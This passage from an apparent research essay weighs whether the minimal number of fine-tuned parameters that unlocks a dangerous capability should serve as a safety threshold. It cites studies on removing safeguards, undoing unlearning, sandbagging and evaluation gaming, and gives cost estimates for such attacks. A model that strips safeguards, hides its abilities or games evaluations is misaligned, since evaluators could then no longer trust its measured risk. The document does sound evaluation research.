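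Malicious fine-tuning also differs from a search for the smallest sufficient change. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous the model could become with a determined effort, so they had no reason to keep the number of trained parameters low. Their result is still a lower bound on what the weights can be made to do, because an attacker with better training data, or with a method invented after August 2025, might get further.

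## Whether the minimal count should set a safety threshold

Malicious fine-tuning measures how dangerous a model can become. A developer could also measure how small a change would make it dangerous, and turn that measurement into a rule. The developer picks a dangerous task $T$, a score $s$ that would be worrying, a family of changes $F$ and a size limit $K$, and treats the model $M$ as having the ability whenever

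$$N(M,T,s,F) \le K$$

where $N$ is the minimal parameter count. Setting $K = 0$ gives the ordinary test, in which the unchanged model has to reach the score. If $F$ allows changes to every weight and $K$ is the total number of weights, the rule becomes a test of full fine-tuning. The proposal is to put the limit somewhere in between, at 1,000 parameters, for example.

Any measured count is only an upper bound on the minimum. If a safety threshold requires that unlocking the capability take more than 1,000 parameters, one successful run with 800 shows that the model does not meet it, but a hundred failed runs with 1,000 do not prove that it does.

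The leading safety frameworks set no limit based on the minimal count. Nordby comes closest by offering the length of a soft prompt as feedback on how accessible a worrying behaviour is. *Bits That Count* also suggests that measuring EDL could help people judge which abilities would be easy to unlock in a deployed model.

### What a limit would add

A thief with stolen weights, a downloader of open ones, or the developer's own next round of training could bring out capabilities that a model doesn't show by default. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) already recommends judging open models by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them through fine-tuning. The social enterprise Concordia AI wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

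A count could also give early warning. Suppose three successive models each score 5% on a dangerous task, but the number of parameters that must be trained to reach 60% falls from 2 million to 50,000 to 400. The developer could notice this 5,000-fold drop, which the default scores don't reflect, and prepare safeguards before a fourth model reaches 60% without that training.

The count might also separate a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't show it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) shows how different those can be. The paper describes small models trained on chess games without the training signal for any move made in check, when the player's king is under attack and the player must respond. One such model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the attack, compared with 2% for a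 model trained normally. By that measure it could barely play these positions. But when there were at least two legal replies, it ranked the move actually played highest among them 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% by chance.

The model had learned from the rest of the game how to choose a good reply, and mainly lacked the rule that it had to reply. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal, their most advanced chess models reached the target with less than 1% of the training tokens needed from scratch, or 3–7.5% counting the steps used to restart the optimizer.

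### Small changes that are expensive to find

The most serious objection is that the number of parameters in an update doesn't measure how hard the update is to find. Finding the 13-parameter update took thousands of problems with an answer key. Someone who wants help with a dangerous laboratory procedure has no such answer key, and a program can't check the result.

Keeping the update small saves the attacker little, because each attempt still runs the whole model and training still passes gradients back through it. An attacker would therefore use whatever adapter size worked most easily and would not care what the smallest sufficient size was.

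A defender of the proposal can reply that latent abilities tend to need little training data to unlock, as well as few parameters. A few good demonstrations often unlocked the password-locked models, and Morris and colleagues cite a study in which RL on one example improved reasoning. But these are separate experiments on different models, and they don't establish that tasks that need fewer parameters generally need less data.

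Another reply is that only one person has to find the update. Thirteen numbers fit in a text message, and everyone who receives them gets the ability without having to find them. This is true, but a rank-8 LoRA for the same model takes about 40 megabytes, which is also easy to share. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to download, which is a reason to plan for the most capable attacker whatever the file size.

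### Limits that drift

The minimal count seems to fall as models grow. If Morris and colleagues are right that a handful of parameters may be enough to train trillion-parameter models for many tasks, nearly every task that training can improve would eventually fall below a threshold of 1,000 parameters.

That tightening would be appropriate if larger models have more latent ability, but arbitrary if each trained parameter just has more effect in them. A control task could help distinguish these explanations. In the chess experiment, Marosi and Antal created a false rule by relabelling the correct replies to check according to a fixed scheme. Models trained from scratch needed almost exactly as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one. Models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the true one, so most of what they had learned was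 specific to real chess.

An evaluator could divide the parameter count for a control, a made-up task of equal difficulty, by the count for the real task. If a larger model needs a tenth as many parameters for both, the ratio stays the same and the count fell because of the model's size. Finding a control of equal difficulty is easy for chess moves but much harder for a long laboratory task.

Counts also depend on the family of changes and on the target. The ranking of three Qwen models changed when the target switched from a share of the gap to a fixed score. A regulator could address this by prescribing one family and one score. The incentives would be harder to fix, because a developer who tries two learning rates will usually measure a higher count than one who tries twenty, and a higher count makes the model look safer.

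A developer might also train a model so that tiny updates fail to unlock the capability but ordinary ones still succeed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that the lack of common tests already encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Using outside testers and checking that the sweep can find a planted ability would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

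### Users who can only type

Most people who use a hosted model can't train it. Nordby accepts that they can't train soft prompts for it either, and recommends soft prompts for use inside AI companies and by approved outside evaluators.

Training could still be informative about hosted models if it reliably brings out at least as much capability as any prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight methods had made these versions "unlearn" some sensitive biology, as measured by a multiple-choice test. The researchers tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the weights or activations.

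On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. It also matched or beat private input attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Only sixteen training steps on at most 128 examples undid every unlearning method that had left the model fluent, and for six of the eight methods a single step recovered over 25 percentage points.

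This makes fine-tuning a useful, though imperfect, upper estimate of what prompts can do. However, the models all came from one parent and had been through unlearning, which may hide knowledge in ways that fine-tuning reverses especially well. On the original Llama model, the best input attack raised the score from 70% to 75%, while the best weight or activation attack reached only 71%, possibly because the input attacks were optimised on test questions and the main fine-tuning attacks trained on biology papers. A developer testing an ordinary model should therefore use both fine-tuning and input attacks.

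The result also concerns scores after training that could change any number of parameters. It supports fine-tuning hosted models during evaluation, a weaker proposal than setting a threshold on update size.

### People who unlock a model, and inputs that do

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could get from a model by prompting it, training it or building tools around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something in ordinary use unlocks dangerous behaviour.

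When a person is trying to unlock the model, the evaluator needs to match that attacker's data, money and skill, and a parameter count is at best a rough guide to those. The count seems more relevant to accidental unlocking, which doesn't require anyone to pay for a training run. If a very small change unlocks a capability, an unusual input might also unlock it.

Even here, a low count is only weak evidence that an input will unlock the capability by chance. The right values for even a few parameters can be almost impossible to hit by chance, and there may be no input that has the same effect as a change to the weights. Soft prompts suit this purpose better than weight changes because they at least act at the model's input. A developer would still want to test the model directly on inputs like those it will receive in use.

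### When full fine-tuning is possible

Full fine-tuning can make any change to the weights that training a subset of them or adding a LoRA update can make. If the best possible full fine-tuning run stays below the dangerous score, training fewer parameters can't reach it either, so a sweep over smaller parameter counts is unnecessary. In practice, an optimizer can miss a good solution, so a few small adapters are worth trying as a check.

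But full fine-tuning can also teach a model capabilities it didn't have. Casper and colleagues observe that with enough data and training, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model. Without some limit on the training, every model would eventually fail the test. The proposal limits the number of trained parameters. A limit on data or money would serve the same purpose, and it would correspond to a resource an attacker has to obtain.

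An attack does the same harm whether the model's ability was latent or taught. If $10,000 of training makes a model dangerous, its developer should treat it as dangerous in the hands of anyone who has the weights and $10,000. The distinction matters more for forecasting, because a latent ability may surface with a better prompt or more ordinary training, while the model would have to learn an absent one from new data.

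Small changes are most useful when full fine-tuning isn't feasible. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. If an outside evaluator can train only a small adapter and reaches the dangerous score with it, that shows the model can be tuned to that score, but failing to reach it is much weaker evidence that the model can't be.

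### Steps, tokens, money and time

Researchers who try to make open models resist harmful training usually measure success by how much training is needed to undo their work. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about sensitive biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Safeguards added after pre-training had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

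Developers' own figures are often too optimistic. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test the defences, the best resist only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to differences in attacks and measures, and offers a common test, which it applies to 21 open models using nine kinds of attack.

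A large number of steps can still be cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* come to

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a realistic speed for one data-centre processor, this takes under nine hours. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, the bill is about $26. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. They think it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting the training data would be.

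Tokens are a steadier unit than steps, because the number of steps also depends on how many examples go into each one. When Marosi and Antal cut their batch size to a quarter, their models needed 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens.

The point at which counting stops can matter as much as the unit counted, so a single number can hide part of how well a model resists retraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method meant to confine unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model. In a comparison that matched the models' general knowledge, this method resisted retraining better than strict filtering for about the first 100 steps. However, the model trained this way returned to the ordinary model's loss in about as many steps as one trained with a weaker filter.

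Compute can be even more confusing, because a filter that holds a model back a great deal can take little fine-tuning to reverse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. On medical text, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Marosi and Antal report that fine-tuning closed this gap with less than 0.2% of the pre-training tokens.

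The costs of data and computing can be combined in one dollar figure. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) assigns a hypothetical price of $1 to a reliable label and 10 cents to an unreliable one. With the best training method at each budget, Llama-3-8B averaged 75% on simple classification tasks for $65, 84% for about $1,000 and 88% for about $4,000. Skill also made a difference at the same budget. At $65, adding two examples to each prompt raised the average from 70% to 75%. Expert labels for a dangerous task would cost far more, but score could still be plotted against budget.

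| Unit | A published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 13 for school mathematics, from Morris and colleagues | All the work of finding them |
| Training examples | A few good demonstrations for many password-locked abilities, from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* | How hard a good example is to get |
| Steps | 16 to undo unlearning, from Che and colleagues | The size of each batch |
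| Tokens | 300 million resisted, from O'Brien and colleagues | The price and rarity of the text |
| Compute | A 7,000-fold handicap, from Rathi and Radford | Data and skill |
| Money | Tens of dollars for thousands of steps, from Casper and colleagues | Anything that isn't for sale |
| Expert time | 80 person-hours with training allowed, in the blind test of sandbagging | Differences between experts |
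| Program length | 4,358 bits for school mathematics, from Vergara-Browne and colleagues | The work of finding the program |

Program length could inform decisions about open release. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that if a model hardly shortens the program needed for an unsafe task, releasing its weights makes the task no easier. But nobody can yet measure how much a model shortens the program for a realistic task.

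Most of these units also don't measure the simplest way around a filter, which is to put the sensitive information in the prompt. O'Brien's filtered models could still use information supplied this way, and someone with the right textbook can supply it without any training steps or trained parameters.

### A threshold on score and cost

These objections leave a reasonable role for the count as supporting evidence. The threshold itself should depend on how well the model can do the dangerous task for someone with a given budget and kind of access. For each relevant actor $a$, with budget $B_a$, the evaluator estimates

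$$S_a = \text{the best score that } a \text{ can reach within } B_a$$

and the model crosses the threshold if $S_a \ge s$ for any of them. Testing can only find a lower bound on $S_a$, so the developer still needs a safety margin.

Tse and colleagues give a usable list of four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers have one machine and can train a LoRA. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of a model developer's own team. An open release reaches all of them, and the strongest can pass a modified model to the weakest, so only the largest budget matters. For a hosted model, the developer can set different budgets for users and for people who steal the weights.

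The curve of score against trained parameters then helps the developer set the margin. If the score is just below the threshold and a hundred parameters bring most of the possible gain, the developer should search harder for a prompt that achieves the same gain, and expect the next model to need less help. If the score climbs only with large adapters and a lot of data, the developer has less reason to expect a sudden jump. By publishing the whole curve, the developer also avoids having to defend a single cut-off. Vergara-Browne and colleagues declined to choose a single combination of program length and performance because they saw no principled way to do it.

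### A sample report

Suppose a developer wants to practise on a harmless task, such as correcting knitting patterns. Each pattern contains one mistake, and a program checks the correction by counting stitches. The developer uses 500 patterns written after the model's training and sets the threshold at 70%. All the figures below are invented.

| Change | Trained parameters | Examples | Computing cost | Expert time | Score (%) |
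|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt found | 0 | 0 | $50 | 20 hours | 34 |
| RL on format only | 1,000 | 3,000 | $400 | 10 hours | 39 |
| RL | 100 | 3,000 | $400 | 10 hours | 52 |
| RL | 1,000 | 3,000 | $400 | 10 hours | 63 |
| RL | 10,000 | 3,000 | $400 | 10 hours | 75 |
| SFT with LoRA | 2.5 million | 50 | $5 | 4 hours | 74 |
| Full fine-tuning with RL | All | 3,000 | $1,500 | 15 hours | 83 |

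The smallest tested change that reaches 70% has 10,000 parameters, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives an estimated minimum of about 4,000. The cheapest change that reaches 70% has 2.5 million parameters and costs $5. A rule based only on size would direct attention to the more expensive method. With a limit of 1,000 parameters, the rule would also class the model as below the threshold, although anyone with the weights, 50 corrected patterns and an afternoon could raise it above the threshold.

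Users who can only type prompts get scores well below 70%, so under the threshold on score and cost, the developer could offer the model through a website with ordinary safeguards. Releasing the weights would cross the threshold. The decisions differ even though the parameter count is the same, because the two groups of users have different access to the model.

The report would also include the seeds, the failed runs, the error of about two percentage points on each score, and a control. For the control, the developer could swap the names of the stitches by a fixed scheme and repeat the sweep. If 10,000 parameters then reached only 41%, the model's existing knowledge of knitting would probably explain most of the original gain.

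### Testing whether counts predict anything

The argument from early warning depends on the untested assumption that abilities with low counts today are the ones people will unlock easily later. The closest evidence comes from Marosi and Antal, who measured how many tokens it took to restore a withheld skill in models at different stages of training. They compared this number with a distance based on how well a model of the same size would do at the same stage if it had received the missing data.

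In chess and on web text, the number of parameters needed fell about tenfold for each unit of progress on this scale (one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7). A good measure of distance can also predict this number when the model's own score barely does. Among 207 runs in which the skill was hardly visible at the start, distance correctly predicted which of two runs needed more parameters in 85% of pairs, compared with 53% for the score and 50% for chance.

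Their distance isn't a parameter count, though, and it would be awkward to use for a dangerous ability, because someone would have to train a second model on the dangerous data and measure its performance. A parameter count needs only the model at hand and some training examples, so it would be worth knowing whether it predicts as well as the distance does.

A suitable study would choose perhaps 40 harmless tasks and several families of models, including some trained with relevant data withheld. Researchers would measure the minimal parameter count for each task and the model's scores before and after a small fine-tuning run, then publish the results before anyone tried to improve on them. Independent teams would then spend a year trying to elicit each ability with newer methods, recording the data, money and time needed to reach a fixed score.

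Forty tasks give 780 pairs per model, enough to see which measure orders the costs best. Comparing tasks within each model would keep differences in scale between models from making a measure look more predictive than it is. The count would have to predict the later costs better than both the default score and the cheap fine-tuning score, because developers would have little reason to pay for a sweep if a $5 training run worked equally well.
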